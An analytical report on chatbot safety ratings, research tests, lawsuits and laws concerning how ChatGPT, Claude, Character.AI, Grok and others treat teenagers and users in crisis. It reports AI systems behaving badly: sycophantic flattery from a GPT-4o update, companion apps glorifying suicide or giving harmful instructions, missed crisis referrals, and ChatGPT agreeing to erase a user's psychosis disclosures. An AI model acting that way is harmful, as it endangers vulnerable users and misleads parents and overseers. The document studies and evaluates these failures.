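Linking scores to outcomes would be difficult, because labs hold the conversations and hospitals hold the medical records. ChatGPT's switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August 2025 might offer a natural experiment, since many people changed models on the same day. But unless researchers knew which patients had been using ChatGPT, they would have to look for a change in hospital admissions across the whole population, and the Los Angeles restaurant grades show how easily such a comparison can go wrong.

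Crisis referral would be easier to study. Kelly Zuromski of Crisis Text Line, a US non-profit that offers support by text message, has pointed out that it is uncertain who follows through on a chatbot's referral and whether the handoff works. A crisis line could ask people how they found it and record which chatbot, if any, had referred them. Dividing the number of people who came from each lab's chatbot by the number of referrals that chatbot made would give a rough estimate of how often people act on the advice.

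## Ratings of chatbot products on sale and how companies answered

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, which models itself on crash testing, tests chatbots in the form teenagers use, with the app's filters, notices and parental settings. It took over a ratings series that Common Sense Media began in 2023. Axios' *Chatbots pose unique risks to teens* (2024) compared the ratings to nutrition labels.

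### How the institute grades a product

The Youth AI Safety Institute describes its procedure in *How we conduct AI risk assessments*. Researchers first ask the company for information, and continue whether or not it replies. They then list the product's features and write a test plan for that product. Where possible, they use accounts registered to children or teenagers, with the age protections switched on. They pose as curious, vulnerable or provocative teenagers, and often send the same prompt several times. People currently do this work, but the institute plans to automate it.

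The researchers grade each product on eight principles: keeping young people safe, working as intended, fairness, putting people first (which includes keeping parents involved), supporting human relationships, trustworthiness, careful use of data, and transparency. The grades are five levels of risk: Minimal, Low, Moderate, High and Unacceptable.

Under the safety principle, the institute tests for five severe harms that it calls Red Lines:

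- facilitating suicide or self-harm;
- facilitating the sexual exploitation of minors;
- facilitating access to dangerous substances;
- reinforcing beliefs that reflect impaired reality, such as delusions;
- facilitating disordered eating.

A product must currently detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures. The institute accepts some false alarms because even one missed disclosure could be fatal.

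For the overall rating, the researchers judge how serious and how likely each documented harm is, and a table converts the two judgements into a level of risk. They don't use an average because it would let a good homework feature make up for a failure with a suicidal child. A severe harm counts as High even if unlikely, and as Unacceptable if it is any more likely than that. The table guides the final rating, but the experts can use their judgement.

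This prevents a product's strengths from masking a dangerous failure, but it gives a lab little credit for partial progress. If a chatbot's severe failures went from "expected" to "infrequent", its rating in the table would still be Unacceptable.

The method also lacks one of the crash test's main strengths, uniformity. IIHS runs the same crash on every car, whereas the institute writes a separate plan with its own thresholds for each product, so two chatbots may get different grades only because they faced different tests.

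### ChatGPT for Teens before and after its launch

ChatGPT for Teens is a set of instructions, classifiers and features that OpenAI turns on for teenagers' accounts, not a separate model. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT on teen accounts in the five weeks before the launch on August 18, 2026, and repeated the same prompts between August 25 and September 28, for a total of more than 4,000. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published on October 7, rated the product Unacceptable and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe for them. ChatGPT was rated Unacceptable on two principles (safety and putting people first), High on four and Moderate on two.

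The tests included 390 different mental health prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them needed a crisis resource, which could be a hotline, a specific professional or a general medical resource. Testers sent these prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent.

| What the reply to these 201 prompts contained | Before launch | After launch |
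|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

ChatGPT missed more than one in four referrals after the launch, but it had missed nearly as many before. The increase of three percentage points is about six prompts, which could easily be chance. It gave hotlines on about 20 fewer prompts, which is less likely to be chance.

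The averages combine very different results across conditions. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression, from 64% to 32% on psychosis, and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm. The share of suicide and self-harm replies with any crisis resource stayed at 88%. On substance use, the share that named a hotline rose from 4% to 58%. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, although the experts judged that none of these prompts needed one. A lab could fix much of this by giving referrals where they are needed, without increasing the total number.

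The institute counted a reply as a miss if it told the teenager to talk to a trusted adult but named no other help. Anthropic, by contrast, includes trusted friends and relatives among the people Claude should direct someone in crisis to. At least 94% of ChatGPT's replies after the launch contained a referral by that broader standard. But there is a good argument for the stricter standard, because the adult at home may be asleep or may be the reason for the crisis.

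ChatGPT fell short of the 95% threshold on three of the five Red Lines: suicide and self-harm, impaired reality, and disordered eating. Although the Red Lines are named after active harms, such as facilitating suicide, the institute found that ChatGPT generally did not facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Instead, it failed to reliably recognise a crisis and say where to get help. The institute also seems to have applied the threshold to more than clear disclosures. It asks OpenAI to name a hotline even when a prompt contains no explicit trigger language, so some of the 201 prompts were probably indirect.

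Clinical reviewers judged much of what ChatGPT wrote after the launch to be sound, and some of it better than before. For example, it refused to help a simulated 13-year-old restrict her eating, recognised signs of physical danger, and repeatedly urged her to tell her mother and see a doctor. The replies were about half as long as before but harder to read, rising from about an eighth-grade reading level to nearly a tenth-grade one.

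Before the launch, nearly all of ChatGPT's replies to the crisis prompts contained a question, generally to check whether the teenager was in immediate physical danger; afterwards, only 13% did. In March 2026, Common Sense Media had criticised Claude for the opposite fault, asking follow-up questions that prolonged sensitive conversations when it should have been handing the person over to human help. The two criticisms are compatible, since asking whether someone has taken an overdose is very different from inviting them to keep chatting. ChatGPT had mostly stopped asking the safety questions but still invited users to continue the conversation. An engineer told only to cut follow-up questions could easily make that mistake.

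Some failures would not have appeared in an API test. After one tester described symptoms of psychosis and then claimed to be joking, ChatGPT agreed to remove the disclosures from its memory. In another conversation about psychosis, ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two replies the user preferred, as part of OpenAI's product testing.

### What the comparison can establish

The institute calls the launch a natural experiment, but acknowledges that the two rounds of testing came one after the other. If OpenAI changed the underlying model between July and late September, the results can't separate the effect of that change from the effect of the teen settings. Sending the same prompts from adult accounts in both periods would have helped, because if those responses had also mentioned hotlines less often, the model would be the more likely cause.

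The institute also did not calculate how often its raters agreed. They would probably agree on whether a reply names a hotline, but deciding which prompts need a crisis resource is much more subjective, and the rate of missed referrals depends on that decision. Even the clinicians who judged replies for OpenAI often disagreed. The tests left out voice conversations, and all the accounts were based in the San Francisco Bay Area.

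These limits mostly weaken the claim that the teen version made ChatGPT worse. They have less effect on the claim that ChatGPT did not reliably refer teenagers to help, because ChatGPT missed the threshold in both rounds.

### The dispute over parental alerts

OpenAI's parental alerts have covered disordered eating as well as self-harm since September 10. To find out what triggers them, the institute created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account. Testers played four teenagers, one suicidal, one self-harming and two with eating disorders, in conversations that lasted from a few minutes to an hour. Every conversation contained explicit disclosures, but no alert arrived.

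Alerts did arrive for accounts that the institute had been using for weeks. One account produced two alerts before the launch, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and one three days after it. Another account produced two after the launch, each within an hour of the testers raising the topic. The institute concluded that alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations, and that a teenager's first disclosure may not trigger an alert, however explicit it is. In its tests of mental health apps designed for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

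OpenAI objected that many of the accounts had not finished linking. It told the institute that alerts become possible only about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts. In ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), the company said that "the bulk" of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active, which would make the findings inaccurate. The institute checked its records, found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and stood by its interpretation.

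The institute did not say how many accounts were in each group, and the dispute depends on that number. The accounts that produced alerts had been in use for weeks, so the delay after linking could explain why they differed from the new ones. An account that had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alert is evidence against OpenAI's explanation, but two or three such accounts would be weak evidence. Linking new accounts, waiting a day and repeating the conversations would largely settle the question.

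Even if OpenAI is right, the test uncovered a delay that parents needed to know about. OpenAI updated its help page, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, after reviewing the institute's draft, and the page now warns that it may take "up to a few hours" after linking before alerts can be sent. A parent who links the accounts one evening out of sudden worry may therefore get no alert that night. The page also explains that trained reviewers look at concerns about self-harm and eating before OpenAI notifies a parent, which may account for some of the delay on older accounts.

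### OpenAI's other objections

The institute also tested OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages. It registered several accounts with an age of 19, and testers behaved like young teenagers for about 1,000 prompts over seven days. They talked about middle school and gave their age as 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies but never moved the accounts to the teen version.

OpenAI's response appears in *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* (Fried, 2026). The company said it deliberately uses several signals to predict a user's age, rather than relying on a stated age, and that a prediction can take up to two weeks. In the meantime, it said, users get some extra protection, though less than in ChatGPT for Teens. A seven-day test was therefore too short to show that the system doesn't work, but it did show that a child can tell ChatGPT their age and still lack the full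 protections a week later.

On referrals, OpenAI told Fried that its own larger-scale data showed hotline resources appearing more often for users under 18 during the period of the test. OpenAI and the institute could both be right. Hotlines became much more common in replies about substance use, so the total could have risen even as replies about depression and psychosis got worse. More teenagers in crisis would also increase the total. To answer the criticism, OpenAI would need to publish, for each condition, the share of conversations needing a referral in which the user received one.

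Some of the disagreement is about what a feature is for. The institute marked ChatGPT down because teenagers could get around the study hours set by their parents. OpenAI said it had designed the study hours to be flexible, though parents may have expected strict limits. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that parents who trusted OpenAI's announcement would expect a chatbot that tells them when their child is in trouble and does not act like a friend. His team found that the chatbot behaved much like the previous version. A rating can be a useful check on such promises even if it doesn't rank companies against each other.

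### How the grades have changed, and how rivals compare

ChatGPT's risk rating was once Moderate, according to Business Standard (2025). Common Sense Media changed it to High in October 2025, then to Unacceptable a year later. The second change came partly from merging two sets of tests. Common Sense Media had separately rated ChatGPT Unacceptable for mental health support in November 2025, and the institute says the combined rating represents the same level of risk as before. It also says the ratings do not directly measure how the product has changed, because the institute has since added the Red Line tests and longer crisis conversations.

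Other chatbots have also received worse grades over time. Common Sense Media's *New Analysis of Generative AI Chatbots Shows Signs of Improvement and Risks* (2024) rated Claude Minimal risk and Gemini Low risk.

| Product | Earlier rating | Latest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Minimal (August 2024) | Moderate (March 2026) |
| Gemini for teenagers | Low (August 2024) | High (September 2025) |
| ChatGPT | Moderate, then High (October 2025) | Unacceptable (October 2026) |
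| Meta AI | | Unacceptable (2025) |
| Character.AI | | Unacceptable (2025) |
| Grok | | Unacceptable (January 2026) |
| AI features in Google Search | | Unacceptable (July 2026) |

Transluce found that models became much safer for people in crisis over roughly the same period. The most likely explanation is that Common Sense Media now expects more and tests different things. In 2024 it praised Anthropic for being clear about Claude's principles and limitations, which has little to do with how Claude responds to a suicidal teenager. IIHS also made its tests harder, but for years it graded each crash test separately, so a carmaker could show improvement on one test while failing another. These ratings give a lab no similar way to show that its chatbot has become safer.

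The closest thing to a direct comparison of the big chatbots was Common Sense Media's November 2025 rating. Its researchers and a Stanford laboratory spent four months testing ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI (Klein, 2025, *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health*). *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Common Sense Media, 2025) noted improvements in how they handled explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but gave chatbots a single rating of Unacceptable for mental health support. The chatbots missed warning signs of other conditions and tended to offer physical explanations for them (Axios, 2025, *Chatbots unsafe for teen mental health support*). A shared rating may be good advice for parents, but it gives none of the four companies a higher-rated competitor to catch up with.

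Claude's Moderate rating is the best in the table, but a parent who saw only the word "Moderate" could miss the reviewers' warning. Common Sense Media's *Claude* praises the chatbot for showing a panel for contacting a crisis line and for holding firm when a tester with symptoms of psychosis refused help, but still advises teenagers not to use it for emotional support. Testers who had shown signs of suicidal thoughts could open a new chat and get information about harmful substances that Claude had refused to give them in the old one. The institute's current table rates a severe harm as at least High, so the reviewers must have judged this failure less severe or used a different standard at the time.

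Google's results differ by product. In Common Sense Media's *Google's Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters*, reviewers said that Gemini's versions for children and teenagers seemed to be the adult chatbot with extra safety features, though both clearly told children that they were talking to a computer. CSBA's *New risk assessment of AI features included in Google Search details concerns* reports that the AI features in Google Search repeatedly missed signs that a child was in crisis. These misses matter partly because children cannot opt out of the features, and someone searching for information may never have chosen to talk to a chatbot.

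### A direct comparison with companion apps

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or other character. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) gave companion apps and general chatbots the same test. The researchers, from a Singapore government agency and the research organisation FAR.AI, used the public apps rather than the API. They created six simulated users, from teenagers to an elderly widow, each at two stages of a suicidal crisis, thinking about suicide and planning it. Each user had ten conversations with each chatbot at each stage, for 960 in total. The chatbots included three Character.AI characters, which the researchers chose to represent a friend, a bully and a therapist.

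An automated judge checked 20 turns of conversation for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as validating harmful beliefs, discouraging human contact or giving dangerous instructions. The same reply could count more than once.

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bully | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, friend | 85.0% |
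| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The gap between the top five and the bottom two is far too large to be due to chance, but GPT-5.5 and Claude differed by only eight conversations out of 120 each, which could be. Both showed at least one harmful behaviour in nearly half of their conversations.

The friendly character did almost as badly as the bully, and the therapist did worst, though a parent might well assume the opposite from the names. Grok recognised a crisis in 85.0% of conversations but still repeatedly behaved harmfully. The companion apps gave crisis referrals far less often than the general chatbots (5.4% compared with 82.9%).

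The chatbots' responses also changed in different ways when a user moved from thinking about suicide to planning it, which a test of only the earlier stage would have missed. The share of GPT-5.5's conversations with five or more harmful instances fell from 23.3% to 10.0%, while Grok's rose from 65.0% to 100%. In 70.8% of the planning conversations with companion apps, the app glorified suicide, encouraged the person to act or gave harmful instructions.

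The exact percentages are less reliable than the broad groups. The judge was an OpenAI model, so it may have favoured GPT-5.5. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours, but that doesn't show that the judge applied them correctly. The simulated users came from Singapore and sometimes wrote in Singlish, the local variety of English, which some chatbots may handle better than others.

Liao and colleagues agree with Common Sense Media that Character.AI and Grok are among the worst and Claude among the best. They disagree most about ChatGPT. The institute gave it the same rating as Character.AI, but Liao and colleagues found repeated harm in GPT-5.5's conversations only about a fifth as often as in Character.AI's. Much of the difference arises because the institute failed ChatGPT mainly for missed referrals and unreliable features for parents, while Liao and colleagues counted harmful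 replies, which the institute also found to be uncommon.

The shared rating still doesn't help a family choose between products. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* advises against anyone under 18 using companion apps, and the institute now gives similar advice about ChatGPT. A teenager who switched from ChatGPT to Replika would probably be worse off, but the overall ratings would not show this. The institute could fix this by testing every product with the same conversations and publishing a separate score for active harm.

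### Changes that followed a rating

Few product changes can be traced to these ratings so far, and the clearest is Google's. After Common Sense Media rated both youth versions of Gemini high risk in September 2025, Google acknowledged that some replies "weren't working as intended" and said it had added protections, according to Business Standard. Google also disputed parts of the method and said some features tested were not available to users under 18. Its statement links the added protections to the problems the reviewers found, but does not show how much safer Gemini became.

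Google and OpenAI both objected that the testers had not used the product as teenagers get it. Carmakers can hardly say this when IIHS buys a car from a dealer, but a chatbot's behavior can depend on the account's age, its history, how long ago a parent linked it and which features it has received. For example, OpenAI switched on alerts for disordered eating more than two weeks into the institute's second round of tests. A rater can prevent some of these disputes by recording the state of every account and asking the company to confirm the record before testing starts.

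OpenAI's correction to its help page is easier to trace, because the institute recorded it in the published rating. The correction changed what parents know but did not change how quickly OpenAI can alert them. The institute had also asked OpenAI to include the time of the conversation in each alert and to publish what triggers one. The help page lists the kinds of concern that can lead to an alert, but it does not say that alerts include the time of the conversation.

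Common Sense Media has also had influence beyond its ratings, which makes their effect harder to isolate. OpenAI consulted it when designing its 2025 parental controls, according to BetaNews' *OpenAI introduces parental controls for ChatGPT*, and Torney called the controls a good starting point. The organisation also campaigns for legislation, sometimes alongside OpenAI. Its private advice may have achieved more than a published grade, or OpenAI may have wanted the advice because it was concerned about getting a bad grade.

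The largest change came from Character.AI, which restricted chatting to adult users. ParentsTogether's *Character AI just became the first major AI chatbot platform* lists research by Common Sense Media, lawsuits and public pressure from parents among the events that preceded the decision. ParentsTogether took part in some of the campaigning, so it has a reason to credit campaigning for the change. This sequence of events doesn't show whether the company would have acted without the research.

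Companies may also fix problems without crediting a critic, so the public record probably understates the effect of ratings. The institute could measure that effect directly by retesting products. It has a starting point, because it shares its findings with companies before publication and notes any product changes they make in response. Common Sense Media says the institute also plans to release tests that developers can run on their own models. For ChatGPT, the next step is to test the same conditions again with new prompts. If ChatGPT started including hotlines again in replies about depression and psychosis, and improved more than chatbots the institute had not recently criticised, that would be much better evidence that a rating had changed a product.

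## What has prompted labs to change their handling of vulnerable users

Most of the large changes labs have made for vulnerable users since early 2025 followed complaints, news stories, a death or a lawsuit. The table lists each change, what happened just before it, and the reason the company gave.

| Date | Change | What had just happened | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 28, 2025 | OpenAI starts withdrawing a GPT-4o update | Users posted examples of extreme flattery | The update was too sycophantic |
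| August 4, 2025 | ChatGPT starts suggesting breaks | Press reports of delusions | GPT-4o had sometimes missed signs of delusion |
| August 26, 2025 | OpenAI publishes plans for users in crisis | The Raine family sued the same day | Recent cases of people in acute crisis |
| August 29, 2025 | Meta stops its chatbots discussing suicide or romance with teenagers | Reuters had published Meta's internal rules | It was still learning how young people use chatbots |
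| September 2025 | OpenAI announces age prediction and launches parental controls | The Raine lawsuit, a federal inquiry and a Senate hearing | Teenagers' safety comes before their privacy and freedom |
| October 29, 2025 | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s | Lawsuits, the same inquiry and a new federal bill | News reports and regulators' questions |
| January 2026 | OpenAI launches age prediction, and Meta suspends teenagers' access to its AI characters | More lawsuits, and a trial of Meta about to start | Meta was building a version with parental controls |
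| August 18, 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | A California bill was close to its final vote | Teenagers would otherwise use less safe chatbots |

### An update withdrawn after three days

The cause is easiest to establish for OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025. OpenAI wrote that May that it had changed the model's training in several ways, including by rewarding replies that users had marked with a thumbs up. The results of its usual tests and a trial with a small share of users looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. Users then shared absurd examples of the model's praise, and within three days the company began restoring the old version. It promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future launches.

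No court, regulator or rater played a visible part. Complaints worked because the flattery was so obvious. They would be a poor way to detect milder sycophancy, which many participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments mistook for objectivity. OpenAI's staff suspected something was wrong, but good trial results outweighed their suspicion. A published sycophancy test would have given them a measurement to weigh against those results, provided they could run it before the launch.

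### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26, alleging that the chatbot had isolated him from his family and become his "suicide coach", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). That day, OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that recent cases had persuaded the company to share its plans now.

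The lawsuit very probably determined when OpenAI spoke. Its effect on what OpenAI built is less clear, since ChatGPT had begun suggesting breaks three weeks earlier. Parental controls are more likely to have resulted from the lawsuit, because OpenAI released them within five weeks of it. In *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, J (2025) wrote that lawsuits and bad headlines had forced the company to take up teen safety. J advises companies on the subject and used to lead Meta's youth policy, so this is an informed opinion, though not inside knowledge of OpenAI.

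Government pressure also increased in the same weeks. In September, California's attorney general told OpenAI he had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's effect on young people, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry, as Fortune (2025) reported. Moore and colleagues counted five congressional hearings on chatbots and mental health that year. OpenAI announced its age-prediction plans on September 16, the day Adam's father testified at one of them, though only the timing connects the announcement to the hearing.

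These pressures were connected to the lawsuit. State senator Steve Padilla introduced California's companion-chatbot bill in January 2025, before Adam died. The day after the Raines sued, Padilla described their allegations in a letter to his colleagues (California State Senate, 2025). Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* says the case and the reports about Meta brought the bill more attention. A stricter law in 2026 bears Adam's name. Some of the lawsuit's influence on labs therefore came through legislators, and anyone judging only by dates would wrongly credit that part to the law alone.

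The pressure did not always make OpenAI more cautious. On October 13, 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Padilla's bill but vetoed a tougher one, AB 1064, which would have kept children from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. He thought it might amount to a ban, according to DLA Piper (2025). The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would relax ChatGPT's restrictions and allow erotica for verified adults. *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (Office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2025) treats the sequence as proof that companies will not regulate themselves. But OpenAI can hardly have developed the plan overnight, and Altman said the company was relaxing the restrictions because it had dealt with the serious mental health problems.

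OpenAI later held back the erotica. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media recalled press reports that one reason was that the age-estimation system was missing too many teenagers. If so, OpenAI withheld a feature that no law prohibited partly because of a measured error rate.

### Why OpenAI built a version for teenagers

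ChatGPT for Teens appeared almost a year after the Raine lawsuit, so the timing is weak evidence of what prompted it. Lauren Jonas, who leads OpenAI's work on youth and families, argued in Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* that teenagers without a safe version would turn to less safe ones. Engadget traces the product to the age-prediction plans that OpenAI announced after Adam Raine's death.

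California's SB 1119 is another plausible cause. The legislature passed the law on August 31, 2026, 13 days after the launch, and many of its requirements match features of the product, including break reminders, parental controls and a ban on romantic talk. Most of these requirements do not take effect until July 2027. OpenAI may have been preparing for the law, but it also took part in the debate over its contents. In a letter to the governor, OpenAI (2026) praised lawmakers for preserving "responsible uses of memory", a feature that ChatGPT for Teens relies on.

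Outside testing may have contributed to OpenAI's goal of alerting parents faster. In November 2025, Common Sense Media found that alerts to parents took from 24 hours to more than 48, and sometimes never came. By the launch, OpenAI was aiming to notify parents within an hour. The company has not linked this goal to the testing, and the lawsuits gave it plenty of other reasons to speed up.

### Other companies under similar pressure

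The reports about Meta are the best evidence that journalism alone can change a company's rules. In August 2025, Reuters obtained an internal document that allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. The wider restrictions for teenagers came two weeks after publication, after senators and state attorneys general had also objected.

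When Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25, 2025, it cited news reports and questions from regulators. It did not mention the lawsuits against it, the first of which dated from October 2024. The lawsuits may well have mattered more than the company wished to say, since Bloomberg Government notes that a judge had already allowed most of the claims in the first case to proceed. The company's stated reasons are useful evidence but probably incomplete.

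Google and Anthropic both acted before the Raines sued. Google was already testing a system that estimates users' ages from signals such as search history and the age of the account. It later added protections to Gemini after a poor rating in September 2025. By early August 2025, the system prompt that Anthropic publishes for Claude included an instruction not to reinforce the beliefs of users who showed signs of mania or psychosis. In December, Anthropic described its crisis banner and its tests for sycophancy. Both companies took these steps without first facing a lawsuit over a death caused by their own chatbots, though they could see what was happening to other companies.

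xAI, which makes Grok, is an informative comparison. The FTC's inquiry covered xAI as well as OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI, Snap, Instagram and Google's parent company, but not Anthropic. If federal questions were enough to make a chatbot safe, Grok should have done better than Claude. In Liao and colleagues' test, it did far worse than both Claude and ChatGPT's model.

Lawsuits do not explain the ranking either. Families sued Character.AI first, yet its characters were among the worst in the same test. The company had responded by removing minors, which reduces their exposure to harmful replies but does not protect suicidal adults. There are too few companies to isolate a cause, but those under similar outside pressure still had very different results.

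### What the lawsuits have settled

In January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 cases alleging that ChatGPT caused mental health problems or suicides, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that there were 33 by December.

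Some cases concern adults and delusions. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who says that ChatGPT deepened his delusions. In a separate federal case over a murder-suicide, the judge let the claims proceed even though OpenAI argued that they were too similar to those in a state case (Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). The ruling was about which court may hear the claims and did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

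Courts have not yet told labs what a chatbot must do for a user in crisis. In November 2026, families suing OpenAI in San Francisco were still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*. A company can still change its product out of fear of a large verdict, but that fear doesn't help its engineers determine which replies would satisfy a jury.

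In the Raine case, OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). His parents say the chatbot encouraged him. Both accounts could be accurate, since the conversations went on for months. A jury will have to decide how much weight to give those referrals without an agreed measure of how a careful chatbot would have behaved over that time.

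### What the laws and official demands require

A rating could gain legal force if a law required independent tests or made companies publish results. The main measures differ on both points.

| Measure | Status | Independent testing or audit | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | No | Data from yearly reports, starting in July 2027 |
| California's SB 1119 | Main duties start in July 2027 | Audits, the first due by 2029 | A high-level summary of each audit |
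| New York's AI companion law | In force since November 2025 | No | No |
| FTC inquiry | Opened in September 2025 | No | No |
| Attorneys general's letter | Sent in December 2025, not binding | Requested | Requested |
| Parents & Kids Safe AI Act | Overtaken by SB 1119 | Audits | Companies' safety policies |

*SB 243*, Padilla's 2025 law, requires companies to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content and referring users to crisis services. It covers adults as well as children. People injured by violations can sue for at least $1,000 for each one. From July 2027, companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data, according to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026).

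The reports must include the number of crisis referrals that the company issued, but comparing these counts could mislead. Suppose one chatbot makes a million referrals when two million were needed, and a smaller one makes 90,000 when 100,000 were needed. The first would report about 11 times as many referrals, though it reached half of the people who needed help and the second reached 90%. The counts could support a rating only if someone also estimated how many users should have received a referral.

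*SB 1119*, known as Adam's Law, is much more detailed but protects only children. Lecher (2026) wrote in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that a company must alert parents when its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) is less strict. A company that decides a threat is credible and imminent must either notify a parent whose account is linked or give the child a quick way to reach a crisis line. If the company knows that serious self-harm has already resulted from the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable.

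Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company must assess the risks to children. The assessment must cite the public benchmarks the company consulted, and a company that used only public benchmarks must explain why it ran no other tests. This requirement is probably the most direct way the law could give a rating influence. The law sets no minimum score, but a company would find it awkward to leave out a well-known test on which its product had done badly.

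An earlier draft of the bill would have come closer to creating a public comparison. According to the Senate committee's April 2026 description, it required yearly audits and an annual public report by the attorney general with a summary of each audit and data on compliance. It would also have given qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data. The final law requires audits every two years, keeps the full reports confidential, and has each company post its own summary. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032, which could leave out many smaller companion apps.

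Newsom signed two related bills in the same week, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors and sets standards for their independence. The office of Jerry McNerney, the senator behind SB 813, describes its framework as voluntary. An organisation that already rates chatbots could apply to work under it, but no lab has to submit to a public ranking.

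Laws elsewhere are narrower. New York requires AI companions to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, and Illinois bans AI from providing therapy, but neither law requires published tests.

The *attorneys general's letter* is the only one of these measures that focuses on delusions. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to leading AI companies with "serious concerns about the rise in sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked for independent audits by groups, including academic ones, that could test models before release and publish the findings without the company's approval. Those terms would suit a safety rater very well. The letter is not legally binding, but the attorneys general can sue under their states' existing consumer laws.

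The FTC ordered companies to explain how they measure and monitor harm to young users, but the orders didn't set a standard or require the companies to publish anything.

The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* began as two rival proposals for the California ballot, one from OpenAI and one from Common Sense Media. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure* reported that OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed AB 1064, which Common Sense Media co-sponsored. The two organisations merged their proposals in January 2026. Common Sense Media (2026) said the measure would require independent safety audits, with the risks reported to the attorney general, and that the group would accept quick action by the legislature instead of a ballot vote. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reported that other safety groups objected that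 the measure would shield companies from accountability. SB 1119 then enacted many of the same ideas.

By August, OpenAI supported a legal requirement for independent audits, which *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) lists among the requirements the company strongly backs. OpenAI's partnership with Common Sense Media also complicates the latter's position as a rater, because it was campaigning alongside a company whose product it later graded Unacceptable. That grade suggests the partnership did not make Common Sense Media more lenient.

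### Whether liability and law make ratings redundant

Labs have made large changes under pressure from lawsuits, journalists and legislators, and the penalties are growing. Under SB 1119, a negligent violation can cost up to $5,000 for each affected child, and an intentional one up to $15,000. A failure that affected 10,000 children could cost up to $50 million if it was negligent and $150 million if it was intentional. A bad rating carries no fine, and the study of US schools that found an effect from accountability laws but none from report cards suggests that consequences change behavior more than published ratings do.

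But penalties work better when companies know what will trigger them. SB 1119 requires "reasonable measures" against several kinds of harmful reply and defines some harms by their effect on a "reasonable child". CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, complained in a coalition letter that judging severe emotional harm this way would be highly subjective. It also doubted that there were enough competent AI auditors. Both complaints are reasons to want a common public test, because auditors need a standard to measure against.

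A comparative result could also give a court evidence that a single company's score could not. Families suing over a defective design can strengthen their case by showing that a safer design was feasible. A rival chatbot's far better handling of the same test conversations in the same period would be evidence of that. The company's lawyers could still point to another test that ranked the products differently. A lab with a good grade would cite that grade in its own defence.

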